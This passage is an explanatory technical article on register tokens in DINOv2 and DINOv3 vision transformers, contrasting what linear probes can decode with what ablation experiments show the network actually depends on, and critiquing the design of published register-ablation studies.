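# Telling decodable information from functional dependence when ablating vision transformer tokens

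## Tokens, registers, probes and ablations

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a list of vectors called tokens. In two recent families of these networks, a simple classifier can identify what an image shows from a single *register token*, an extra vector that stands for no part of the image. Replacing the register tokens with zeros severely reduces the network's performance on tasks such as classification, but Parodi, Matelsky and Segado found in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) that replacing them with the register tokens of a different image does almost no harm.

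Zeroing the registers hurts task performance, but replacing them with registers from another image does not. The second result suggests that the tasks don't require what the registers hold about the image, so the damage from zeroing needs another explanation. That explanation depends on how the network moves information from one token to another.

### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies the transformer architecture from language processing to pieces of images instead of words. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The network then flattens the pixel values of each patch into a vector (16 × 16 ×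 3 = 768 numbers for a colour image) and multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$, the same for every patch, to produce a *patch token*, a vector of $D$ numbers. The width $D$ stays constant through the whole network and is 384 in ViT-S and 768 in the larger ViT-B.

One more token joins the list: the *[CLS] token*, short for "class". Its starting value is a learned vector, the same for every image, and its final value serves as the summary of the whole image. The network also adds a learned position vector to each token, because nothing else would record where in the image a patch came from. The full input to the first block is

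$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel vector of patch $i$ and each entry in the brackets is one token. From here on, "token" means one of these vectors at any depth in the network, and its "activation" is the value it has at a particular layer for a particular image.

### What a block does

The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, twelve of them in both ViT-S and ViT-B. Each block makes two additions to every token:

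$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))$$
$$z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, MLP is a multilayer perceptron (a small two-layer network), and LN is LayerNorm. Each token is therefore a running total, and after block 7 it is its starting vector plus fourteen additions.

Attention is the step where tokens exchange information. Three learned linear maps turn the normalised vector of each token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each with $D_h$ entries. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much of the other token's value flows in:

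$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The fraction on the left is the softmax function. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one for each receiving token. Changing one token's key therefore shifts the weights on all the others, even though their keys stay the same. A block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (twelve in ViT-B, with 64 entries each), then joins their outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix.

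The MLP, by contrast, works on each token alone. Attention is thus the only route by which anything in one token can reach another.

LayerNorm acts at the entrance to attention, at the entrance to the MLP, and once more on the final output. For a token $x$ it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $D$ entries of that one token, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Within a block, LayerNorm rescales only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP and leaves the running total as it was. Doubling a token's length hardly changes what the next attention step receives from it, though later additions then count for less against the longer vector.

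### Register tokens

Registers were introduced to fix a defect in vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model ended with a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These *outlier tokens* appeared mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned to reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image. Outlier tokens therefore keep little information about their own patches, which hurts any task that depends on what is at those locations.

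Darcet and colleagues fixed this by supplying spare tokens, called registers, from the start. Like [CLS], a register begins as a learned vector that is the same for every image. It goes through every block with the patch tokens, under the same rules, and the network discards it at the output. In models with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches, and the registers had the high norms instead. One register was enough to clear the visible artefacts, but classification kept improving with more. They chose four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

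A register starts out identical for all images, so any information it holds about a particular image must have come in through attention. The part of its activation that varies between images is its *image-specific content*. The network discards the registers in both training and use, so no training objective scores them directly. Training shapes a register only through its effect on other tokens.

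### Three model families

The experiments most relevant to the puzzle compare DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3 with four registers. Meta developed all three models, which are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without human labels.

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. One part of the objective compares the two networks' [CLS] tokens for different crops of the same image. Another part hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and compares the two networks' tokens at those positions. The objective therefore trains both [CLS] and the patch tokens directly. The smaller DINOv2 models were distilled from the largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by training them to reproduce its outputs.

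In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the teacher up to 6.7 billion parameters and ran into a new problem. Over long training runs, the patch tokens became less local, with each patch coming to resemble many unrelated patches. Segmentation got worse while classification kept improving. This happened with registers in place and with stable patch norms, so it is a different problem from the outliers. Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, penalises the network when the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image drift from those produced by an earlier version of the model. Parodi and colleagues describe DINOv3 as using "Gram-anchored distillation", which is a little misleading for the small models they tested, because Siméoni and colleagues applied the anchoring to the large teacher and then distilled the small models from it without anchoring.

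| Family | Registers | Patch side | Patch tokens at 224 × 224 | All tokens | Position information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0 | 14 pixels | 256 | 257 | learned vectors, added at the input |
| DINOv2 with registers | 4 | 14 pixels | 256 | 261 | learned vectors, added at the input |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 16 pixels | 196 | 201 | rotary embeddings (RoPE), applied inside attention |

The comparison between the two DINOv2 rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the registers. DINOv3 differs in patch size, position scheme and training recipe, and Parodi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute a difference between DINOv3 and the other models to any one of these.

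Parodi and colleagues tested ViT-S and ViT-B, which have about 21 and 86 million parameters. Darcet and colleagues found outliers in DINOv2 only at the next size up, ViT-L, and above. So the registers in the tested models are not replacing outlier tokens that DINOv2 models of the same size would have had without them.

### Frozen features and the four tasks

Networks like these are meant for reuse. In a *frozen-feature evaluation* the experimenter leaves all the network's weights alone, runs images through it, and solves a task with the tokens that come out, either by comparing them directly or by training a very small classifier on them. The alternative, fine-tuning, would let the whole network adjust to the task. Parodi and colleagues worked only with frozen features, from the last block after the final LayerNorm. (They call it layer 11, because they count from zero.) Their four tasks are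 these:

- *Classification.* A linear classifier assigns each image to one of 1,000 categories on the basis of its [CLS] token. The images are a 50,000-image subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The score is the share of test images for which the top guess is right.
- *Retrieval.* From each of 2,000 ImageNet images the experimenters made two altered views by random cropping, colour changes and mirroring. The score is how often the nearest neighbour of one view, by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), is the other view of the same image.
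- *Patch correspondence.* For a patch in one image, the procedure looks for the most similar patch token in a second image and checks whether it lies at the right place. One version uses 2,000 synthetic pairs with known matches and accepts an error of one patch. Another uses 12,234 pairs of real photographs from a benchmark called SPair-71k, which covers 18 categories of object.
- *Segmentation.* A linear classifier labels every patch token with one of 21 classes, in images from the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset. The score is mean intersection-over-union: for each class, the area where prediction and truth overlap, as a fraction of the area that either one covers, averaged over the classes.

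A task's *readout* consists of the tokens and the classifier that supply its answer. Classification and retrieval use a summary of the whole image, while correspondence and segmentation use the patch tokens and are therefore called dense tasks. None of these four tasks uses the registers. In the DINOv3 sample code in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the output lists [CLS] first, then the registers, then the patches, and the code skips the registers to get the patch features. A change to a register can therefore affect a score only by altering what [CLS] or the patch tokens take up through attention in a later block.

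### Reading a token and needing it

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on frozen activations to predict a label. For an activation $x$, it computes one score per class, $Wx + b$, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how easily the label can be decoded from the activation.

The classification task above is itself a linear probe on [CLS]. Linear probes can also be used as a diagnostic on tokens that no task uses. Darcet and colleagues did this when they trained a classifier to predict an image's class from just one of its patch tokens. A probe on a register is also diagnostic.

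In an *ablation*, the experimenter overwrites a component's activation while the network is running, runs the later blocks on the result, and measures how much task performance drops. Zero-ablation overwrites the activation with the zero vector. In machine learning, the word also has an older meaning, which is retraining a model with some ingredient left out, as when Darcet and colleagues trained separate models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. The two kinds of ablation can easily give different results, because a model trained without registers has adapted to their absence, while a model that loses its registers midway through a computation has weights that were trained with four more tokens present.

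What a classifier can decode from a token is a separate question from how much task performance drops when the token's content changes.

A probe tests whether information can be read from a register. It predicts the image's label from the register's activation alone, so it would score the same if every later block ignored the register. The class may well be readable from a register but also present in [CLS] and the patch tokens, in which case the tasks don't need the register's copy. Conversely, the later blocks are nonlinear and might use information that a linear probe misses. Parodi and colleagues say their own probes of single registers describe "representational structure but not functional necessity".

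An ablation comes closer to answering the question about loss because it runs the rest of the network and scores the result. But some vector has to fill the slot once the content is removed, and the later blocks respond to that vector as much as to the absence of the old one. If accuracy collapses when that vector is zero, the cause may be the missing content or the zeros.

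## What it means that class information can be decoded from a token

The idea that a register holds valuable information about the image comes from probing experiments that began before registers were introduced. Darcet and colleagues first probed the outlier tokens of DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model. They ran each image through the network, picked one patch token at random from either the outliers or the normal patches, and trained a linear probe to predict the image's class from that token alone.

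On ImageNet, the probe reached 69.0% accuracy with an outlier token, 65.8% with a normal patch and 86.0% with [CLS]. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so all three kinds of token hold a lot of class information. The outliers' lead over normal patches is small on ImageNet but much larger on datasets with finer distinctions between classes. On Aircraft, where the classes are models of aeroplane, accuracy was 79.1% for outliers, 17.1% for normal patches and 87.3% for [CLS]. The gaps were similar for cars and birds.

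Local information was harder to decode from the outlier tokens. A linear probe recovered the position of a normal patch in the image 41.7% of the time, but that of an outlier only 22.8% of the time. These probes are the evidence for Darcet and colleagues' view that the network stores global information in redundant tokens. They also proposed that the network retrieves this information, but probing the token can't show that.

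Darcet and colleagues then checked whether a register takes over the outliers' role by comparing a model trained without registers to one trained with a single register, again on Aircraft. A probe on the register reached 71.1%, compared with 73.3% for outliers in the model without registers. The 79.1% above comes from a different experiment. Scores for [CLS] and normal patches changed by about a point or less. The class information that had been in the outliers now seemed to be in the register.

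### The same probes on other architectures

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the classification probes on six models and counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. Every model therefore has outliers by definition, even the small DINOv2-S, whose feature maps show no artefacts.

| Model | Type | [CLS] | Outlier | Normal patch |
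|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | self-supervised | 81.6% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| DINOv2-S | self-supervised | 74.8% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| DeiT3-M | trained on class labels | 81.1% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| OpenCLIP-B | trained on images with text | 75.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| Swin-S | hierarchical | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| PVT-b2 | hierarchical | 80.9% | 63.5% | 69.3% |

(Swin-S and PVT-b2 have no [CLS] token, so their figures in that column are for the average of the final patch tokens.)

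Outliers lead clearly in three of the six models. The lead nearly disappears in DINOv2-S, as expected for a model without real outliers, and the order reverses in PVT-b2. A large norm therefore does not reliably indicate that a token holds information about the whole image.

The DINOv2-G row also shows how much a probe's score depends on how the experimenter trains it. Outliers beat normal patches by 18 points here, compared with 3 points in the original experiment, mostly because normal patches score 50.0% instead of 65.8%. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained on 200,000 ImageNet images that each contained at least one outlier, which may explain part of the difference. It is therefore safer to compare tokens within one experiment than across experiments.

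Their next test comes closer to asking what the registers add. They took DINOv2 models with four registers and trained linear ImageNet classifiers on three different inputs, joining the vectors end to end:

| Classifier's input | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and patch average | 82.28% | 85.07% | 86.62% |
| [CLS], patch average and registers | 82.12% | 84.92% | 86.74% |
| Patch average and registers | 81.60% | 83.44% | 86.58% |

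Adding the registers changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in all three models and lowered it in two. A linear classifier can apparently already get any class information in the registers from [CLS] and the patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that the registers' information may overlap with that of [CLS].

They also take the strong scores in the last row as further proof that registers hold global information. This is less convincing because they trained no classifier on the patch average alone, so the patches might account for nearly all of that accuracy. The test also doesn't show whether the network needed its registers to compute the output. The registers were present during the whole computation, and [CLS] may have received information from them in an earlier block.

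### One register at a time

Parodi and Segado (2026), in *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, probed each of the four registers, R1 to R4, separately. In the small DINOv2 model with registers, R1, R3 and R4 each gave between 61% and 64% accuracy on ImageNet. The [CLS] token, which is trained to summarize the image, gave 67.3%, so the class can be decoded from any one of these three registers almost as accurately as from [CLS].

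In DINOv3, by contrast, only R3 scores high, at about 50%, against 62% for [CLS]. The team's later figures are 50.5% for R3, 15.2% for R2 and 4.1% for R1, slightly above the 50.1%, 12.5% and 3.0% in the article by Parodi and Segado.

The team's publications contradict each other about R2 in DINOv2. A figure caption in the article calls R2 a "low-accuracy outlier", meaning that it scores far below the other three registers. In the supplement to their later paper, Parodi and colleagues name R2 as the DINOv2 register with the most decodable class information. They observe that in each model, zeroing the most decodable register disturbs attention more than zeroing any other. Neither text gives a score for R2.

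The article's version seems more likely. If the supplement were right, R2 would have to score above 64%, yet the article lists only the other three registers as carrying class information and describes R2 as resembling dark, featureless patches. This is an inference from descriptions, so R2's score needs checking before anyone relies on it. It can be checked against the plotted results or by rerunning the probe from the code, which takes little compute because it only involves training one linear layer on each register's activations. Until R2's score is confirmed, only DINOv3's R3 supports the link between decodability and disturbed attention.

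Based on their experiments, Parodi and Segado advise people who extract features from these models to include the registers. The ImageNet results from the classifiers that Baxevanakis and colleagues trained do not support this advice.

### Why a probe can succeed on information the network ignores

An experimenter trains a probe outside the network, with labels the network was never given. The probe can learn any direction in the activation that separates the classes. The network's later weights are already fixed and may not respond to that direction.

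A toy case shows how far apart the two can be. Let $y = +1$ for images of cats and $y = -1$ for images of dogs. At the end of the computation, [CLS] holds the number $c = y$ and a register holds the number $r = y$. The readout computes

$$s = 1 \cdot c + 0 \cdot r$$

and answers "cat" when $s$ is positive. It is right for every image. A probe trained on $r$ alone is also right for every image, so it scores 100%. Now overwrite the register with $-y$, which gives it the wrong class every time. The same probe falls to 0%, but $s$ is still equal to $y$ and the task's accuracy is still 100%. The register's class code was perfect and the task made no use of it.

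In a real transformer the zero weight would sit inside attention. Let $n$ be the register's activation after LayerNorm. Other tokens receive something from the register only through its key $W_K n$ and its value $W_V n$. Suppose that a change of class shifts $n$ by a vector $\delta$ for which

$$W_K\,\delta = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad W_V\,\delta = 0$$

in every head. The register's key and value are then the same for both classes, and attention passes on nothing about the difference. A probe with weights $W$ faces no such restriction. Its scores shift by $W\delta$, and training will make that shift large if it helps to predict the label. The register's own MLP could still convert $\delta$ into something that a later block's keys and values do pick up, so information that one block ignores isn't necessarily lost to the rest of the network.

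Darcet and colleagues found what may be a partial example in OpenCLIP. They ran LOST, a method for finding objects without labels, on the model's internal vectors. In the model without registers, the outliers showed up as spots in maps made from keys and queries, but not in maps made from values. They concluded that the outliers appear to lie in the null space of the value projection, the set of directions that $W_V$ maps to zero. The evidence is visual, and they left the investigation for future work. The evidence also concerns whatever makes the outliers stand out, which need not be their class information. Since the outliers' keys did differ, these tokens could still affect where attention goes.

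For registers, there is a simpler reason to doubt that the decoded information matters. The scores of 61–64% come from the output of the last block, after the final attention step. None of the four readouts includes the registers, so changing a register's final value cannot change any task's score, however well a probe can decode class information from that value.

Only the registers' values in earlier blocks can matter, and a linear probe can decode much less class information from those. Parodi and Segado report that through layer 8 (counting from zero), probe accuracy for every token stayed below 6% in DINOv2 with registers and below 14% in DINOv3. They call this "near-random", which is too strong because chance is 0.1%, but these accuracies are far below the final scores. Accuracy for DINOv3's R3 rose to 28.9% at layer 10, the last point at which its value could still affect another token.

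One theoretical result does tie decoding to use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept. It describes a proof by Park and colleagues that unifies the two claims, given a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. But the proof covers only the vector from which a language model's output layer directly computes the answer, and a register is never in that position.

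### Encoding without need in language models

Researchers working on language ran into this problem earlier. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished and produced a large catalogue of information present in activations. They warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

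Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, designed an experiment in which a probe looked for information that the network did not need for its main task. That task was natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The probe looked for the tense of the main verb. They trained the network only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the original 393,000, so tense could not help it choose the right answer.

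They trained sentence encoders on this set, froze them, and trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large random sample of the full data, where tense did vary. One encoder averaged the states of a recurrent network over the sentence. The probe's accuracy was 82.8% when this encoder had been trained without variation in tense and 82.9% when it had been trained with it, compared with 50% for chance. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across all three properties and four encoders, removing the variation lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

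Much of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%, which is still above chance. In separate synthetic tasks, they found that probes could decode a property from the models well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

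These encoders were not transformers, and the probed properties were grammatical, so the numbers don't transfer to vision, but the mechanism plausibly does. A network's input contains a lot of correlated information, and training doesn't necessarily remove what the task doesn't need. A register collects a weighted mixture of values from patches, and normal patches already hold enough class information for a probe to do well, so some of it could end up in the register as a by-product.

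### Control tasks

A probe might also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading out information already present in the activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this. They gave every word type in the vocabulary a random label and trained the usual probe to predict those labels from the network's activations. Since the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. They defined the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does well on both, its accuracy mainly reflects its own ability to learn labels.

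Image labels need a somewhat different control. A probe on text can score well by memorising words, because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. The test images in an ImageNet probe are new, so this kind of memorisation doesn't help. It is more informative to compare the result with the same probe on a normal patch token at the same layer, as in Darcet and colleagues' experiments, or on the same token in a network with random weights. The random-weights comparison shows how much class information survives simply because the image passes through the architecture.

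Controls of this sort make it more credible that the information is in the token, but they don't show whether the network uses it. In the toy case above, the register holds the class code exactly, so the probe would pass any reasonable control even though the readout's weight on the register is zero. Ravichander and colleagues also guarded against memorisation, by keeping the words that reveal a property in the training sentences out of the test sentences, and their probes still recovered the unneeded properties. Settling whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as deleting only the class information from a token (amnesic probing).

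### Tokens that matter without carrying the class

The opposite mistake is to infer from a low probe score that a token is unimportant. Attention weights must sum to one, so a token that receives a large share of the weight, known as an attention sink, reduces what all the others contribute. It can do this even if it is the same for every image and so carries no class information.

Suppose that [CLS] draws on 196 patch tokens and one register. The scores that enter the softmax are 0 for each patch and $\ln 196 \approx 5.28$ for the register. The register then gets a weight of

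$$\frac{196}{196 + 196} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and the patches share the other half. Let the register's value be zero, and let the patches' average value be 1.0 for a cat and 0.6 for a dog. [CLS] receives 0.5 for a cat and 0.3 for a dog, and a readout with its threshold at 0.4 classifies every image correctly.

Changing the register's key so that its score is also 0 lowers its weight to 1/197. [CLS] then receives about 0.995 for a cat and 0.597 for a dog. Both are above the threshold, so the readout classifies every image as a cat. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The register's activation was the same for every image, so no probe could have beaten chance on it, and replacing it with the register from any other image would not have changed the output.

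DINOv3's R1 has some features of this case. In the last block, R1 receives 21.1% of [CLS]'s attention, more than any other register, although a probe on its final value scores only 3–4%. The probe's score one block earlier is a fairer measure, because [CLS] attends to the value from that block. That score is 10.7%, still well below R3's 28.9%. The timing in DINOv2 is also consistent with this case. Parodi and colleagues found that [CLS] gives about 20% of its attention to the registers by layer 6, before a linear probe can decode much class information from any token.

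Attention alone doesn't establish that R1 matters, because a large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing to [CLS]. A low probe score is also weak evidence that information is missing. Lee and colleagues describe linear probes on a small language model trained on records of Othello games. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when predicting whether a stone was black or white, but 99% when predicting whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent. R1 may likewise hold class information in a form that a linear probe misses, or information about the image that doesn't correspond to ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

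## Stating the dependence claim and choosing layers and readout

Probing can't show whether a task depends on a token, so the experimenter has to change the token and measure how performance on the task changes. But "the network needs its registers" can mean at least three things, and no single change to the tokens tests all of them.

- *The task needs the registers' content*, meaning what they hold about this particular image. To test this, give the network the registers of another image. They look normal to the later blocks but describe the wrong picture.
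- *The task needs a plausible activation in the register slots.* Any image's registers would do, as long as the later blocks receive something like what they met in training. To test this, compare another image's registers with an implausible filler such as zeros.
- *The task needs the slots to exist.* To test this, compare another image's registers with no registers at all.

Let $A(v)$ be the task's accuracy when the register slots hold $v$. Let $r_x$ be the image's own registers and $r_{x'}$ those of another image. Zero-ablation measures the left-hand side of this equation:

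$$A(r_x) - A(0) = \underbrace{[A(r_x) - A(r_{x'})]}_{\text{wrong content}} + \underbrace{[A(r_{x'}) - A(0)]}_{\text{implausible activation}}$$

Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing the registers in the small DINOv3 model lowers classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Without a plausible replacement, we cannot divide this 36.6-point drop between the two terms on the right.

### Removing the slots

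Zeroing a register doesn't remove it, because the zeroed token still takes part in the softmax and can still draw attention. To remove it, the experimenter masks attention to it by setting every other token's score for it to $-\infty$ before the softmax, in every block. Its weight is then exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - a_i}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} A_{ij}$$

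where $a_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ used to give to the registers.

The toy attention sink from the previous section shows why this needs its own test. Swapping in another image's register would leave accuracy at 100%, but masking the register would double the weight on the patches, push both cats and dogs over the threshold, and cut accuracy to 50%.

Masking disturbs the network too. In the last block of the small DINOv3, 29.1% of the attention from [CLS] goes to the registers. In a head with that share, masking multiplies every other attention weight by 1/(1 − 0.291), or about 1.41. For the small DINOv2 with registers, the share is 17.9% and the factor is 1.22. A drop under masking would therefore show that the network as trained depends on the register slots, but not that the slots do more than keep the other attention weights at their usual scale. The absence of a drop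 would be easier to interpret.

Parodi and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the presence of plausible register-like activations. Their comparison with zeros supports this in the sense that zeros harm performance and plausible vectors don't. But they ran no masking condition, so it doesn't follow that performance would drop if the slots held no vector at all.

Two other results are relevant to the slots, but neither replaces the missing test. The small DINOv2 trained without registers scores 73.2% on the same classification task, against 67.3% for the one with registers, so the task doesn't require them. But that model never had registers to rely on. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) added an untrained token at test time to models trained without registers, to mimic a register. This suggests that a spare slot can be useful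 even when training has put nothing in it, but it doesn't show that a model trained with registers needs them.

A dependence claim should also name the model. Parodi and colleagues tested only ViT-S and ViT-B. *Register and [CLS] tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) reports that in large vision transformers, information extracted from the registers dominates the global information. Replacing the registers' content might well reduce performance more in those models than in ViT-S and ViT-B.

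### Replacing after every block or after one

Parodi and colleagues overwrite the register slots after each block. The next block reads the replacement and adds updates to it, and then the code overwrites the result with a new replacement. Nothing about the image can build up in the registers and pass to the other tokens.

Replacing a register after only one block is a weaker intervention. The register is a running total, so after a replacement $\tilde r_k$ at block $k$, the next block produces

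$$r_{k+1} = \tilde r_k + (\text{attention update}) + (\text{MLP update})$$

and the attention update includes values from this image's own patches. The register starts to fill up with information about the right image again, and block $k+2$ can read it. If accuracy holds, the task may not need the content, or the register may have recovered it in time.

Replacement after every block is therefore the stricter test of the content claim, though it has one possible gap. Parodi and colleagues start "from block 1", and elsewhere they number layers from zero. If they do so here, the first block's output reaches the second block intact, which leaves only a brief, early route for image-specific content.

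However, replacement after every block can't show which layers a dependence arises in. Parodi and colleagues acknowledge that replacements at single layers, or only at late ones, might reveal dependencies that their method misses. For example, if [CLS] had already taken up a lot of information from the original image's registers, a late replacement could introduce conflicting information.

Replacing a register only after the last block can't affect a [CLS] probe, because no attention step remains. *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* describes zeroing token outputs "at the final transformer layer", but it reports the same 36.6-point drop as the team's later paper, which describes zeroing them earlier. Zeroing the final register outputs would have caused no drop, so the zeros must have gone in earlier, as the later paper describes.

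The same fact provides a simple check on ablation code. Replacing the registers only after the last block should leave the [CLS] score unchanged. If the score changes, the code is overwriting the wrong token.

### Why dependence seems to appear only in the last layers

Parodi and colleagues also trained [CLS] classifiers at different depths, with and without zeroed registers. The accuracy gap appears only at the last two layers, 10 and 11. They infer that the functional link between [CLS] and the registers forms late, even though [CLS] starts attending to the registers much earlier.

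The trouble is that there was little accuracy to lose before then. At layer $\ell$, the largest drop that any ablation can cause is roughly

$$A_{\text{full}}(\ell) - 0.1\%$$

because 0.1% is chance. Up to layer 8, unablated accuracy is below 6% in the small DINOv2 with registers and below 14% in DINOv3. Even an ablation that destroyed all class information at those layers couldn't produce anything like the drops at the last layer, which are 18.9 and 36.6 points. This is a floor effect.

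The experiment also varied the layer at which the classifier reads [CLS], but not where the registers are zeroed. By layer 11, [CLS] has passed through many blocks with zeroed registers. The damage might have begun in the third block and become detectable with a classifier only once class information was easy to read.

The effect may begin earlier. In DINOv3, zeroing the registers *improves* [CLS] accuracy at intermediate layers and reduces it at later ones. Parodi and colleagues suggest that the network comes to rely on the registers being present only as class information consolidates. That may be right, but these classifiers were trained for less time and with a single random seed, and the improvement itself means that the registers already affect [CLS] before layers 10 and 11.

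A better way to find where a dependence arises is to keep the readout at the last layer and vary the block where the intervention starts. One could replace the registers from block $k$ onward, for each $k$ from 1 to 11, and plot the final accuracy. Another option is to use a task that the middle layers can already do. Patch correspondence peaks at layers 6 to 8 in the DINOv2 models, so accuracy at those layers would have plenty of room to drop.

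### The [CLS] control

If replacing the registers does no harm, the replacement method might be unable to do harm anywhere. A *positive control* tests this by applying the method where it should cause a drop. Parodi and colleagues replaced [CLS] with its mean, and classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros. They take this as evidence that [CLS] content matters and that only the registers tolerate replacement. In their workshop supplement, they go further and describe the result as "confirming CLS carries all image-specific class signal".

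But the set-up guarantees this result. The ablation replaces [CLS] after every block, including the last, where the classifier reads it. The classifier therefore receives the same vector $m$ for every image, computes the same scores $Wm + b$, and predicts the same class for all 10,000 images. With 1,000 equally common classes, its accuracy is 0.1%.

Any network would score 0.1% on this test, even if none of its blocks used [CLS]. Ablating the registers would give the same score if the classifier read from them instead. The result also doesn't show that [CLS] holds all the class information, since the classifier doesn't take the patch tokens as input.

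A more informative version would replace [CLS] after every block except the last, so that the final block runs normally and the classifier receives a vector that differs between images. The mean is a better filler than another image's [CLS], because the other image's class information would stay in the running total and directly bias the classifier's output. Even with the mean, part of any drop would be direct, because the classifier's input still includes what was in the running total before the final block.

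This control might also show almost no drop. *Lab Note* (2026) reports that later layers of vision transformers don't use the information in [CLS], although label information is available there. If the same is true of the DINO models, the result would be interesting but would not prove that the method can detect a dependence.

Patch tokens make a safer positive control. The [CLS] classifier doesn't take them as input, so replacing them can affect its output only through attention, as with the registers. Replacing all of them from the start would remove the image and guarantee failure again. It would be better to replace a growing share, say 10%, 25% and 50%, with tokens from the same positions in another image. Four tokens would probably be too few, since zeroing four random patches lowered accuracy by at most 1 point in the small models and 2.3 in the larger ones. The share at which accuracy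 begins to fall would indicate how much content must be lost before the test detects it.

The dense tasks are another option, because they don't read [CLS] either. In the small DINOv2 without registers, zeroing [CLS] lowers segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7% and correspondence from 72.0% to 56.1%. In the two small models with registers, the drops are below one point. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers protect the patch tokens from depending on [CLS]. The set-up doesn't guarantee this result, but the result comes from zeroing [CLS], and they report mean-substitution of [CLS] only for classification. Repeating the dense tasks with another image's [CLS] would test their conclusion by their own standard. If the scores still fell, the test would also serve as the positive control.

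### Fixed and retrained classifiers

An experimenter can score an ablation either with a linear classifier trained once on normal activations and kept fixed, or with a new one trained on the activations from each ablated network.

Suppose that an ablation moves every image's [CLS] vector by the same amount $d$. A fixed classifier then computes

$$W(x + d) + b = (Wx + b) + Wd$$

The extra term $Wd$ favours the same classes for every image and can greatly reduce accuracy. A retrained classifier can recover all the original predictions by learning the bias $b - Wd$, so its accuracy would not drop. The class information is preserved whether or not the classifier is retrained.

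A fixed classifier measures whether an existing system would keep working, while a retrained classifier measures whether the class can still be decoded linearly from the readout. Unchanged accuracy is more convincing with a fixed classifier, which has had no chance to adapt, and a large drop is more convincing with a retrained one, because a simple shift can't explain it.

Parodi and colleagues give the training settings in detail but don't specify whether they retrained the classifier for each condition, so it is unclear whether their scores measure decodable information or functional dependence. The improvement at DINOv3's intermediate layers suggests retraining, at least in that experiment, because a classifier trained on normal activations would be unlikely to do better on activations from a disturbed network. The released code should show whether they retrained it, and anyone comparing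 new results with these scores needs to check.

Correspondence doesn't have this problem because it compares patch tokens directly and has no classifier to retrain. The replacements also left its scores almost unchanged, so the main finding doesn't depend entirely on the answer.

### Tasks that read the registers

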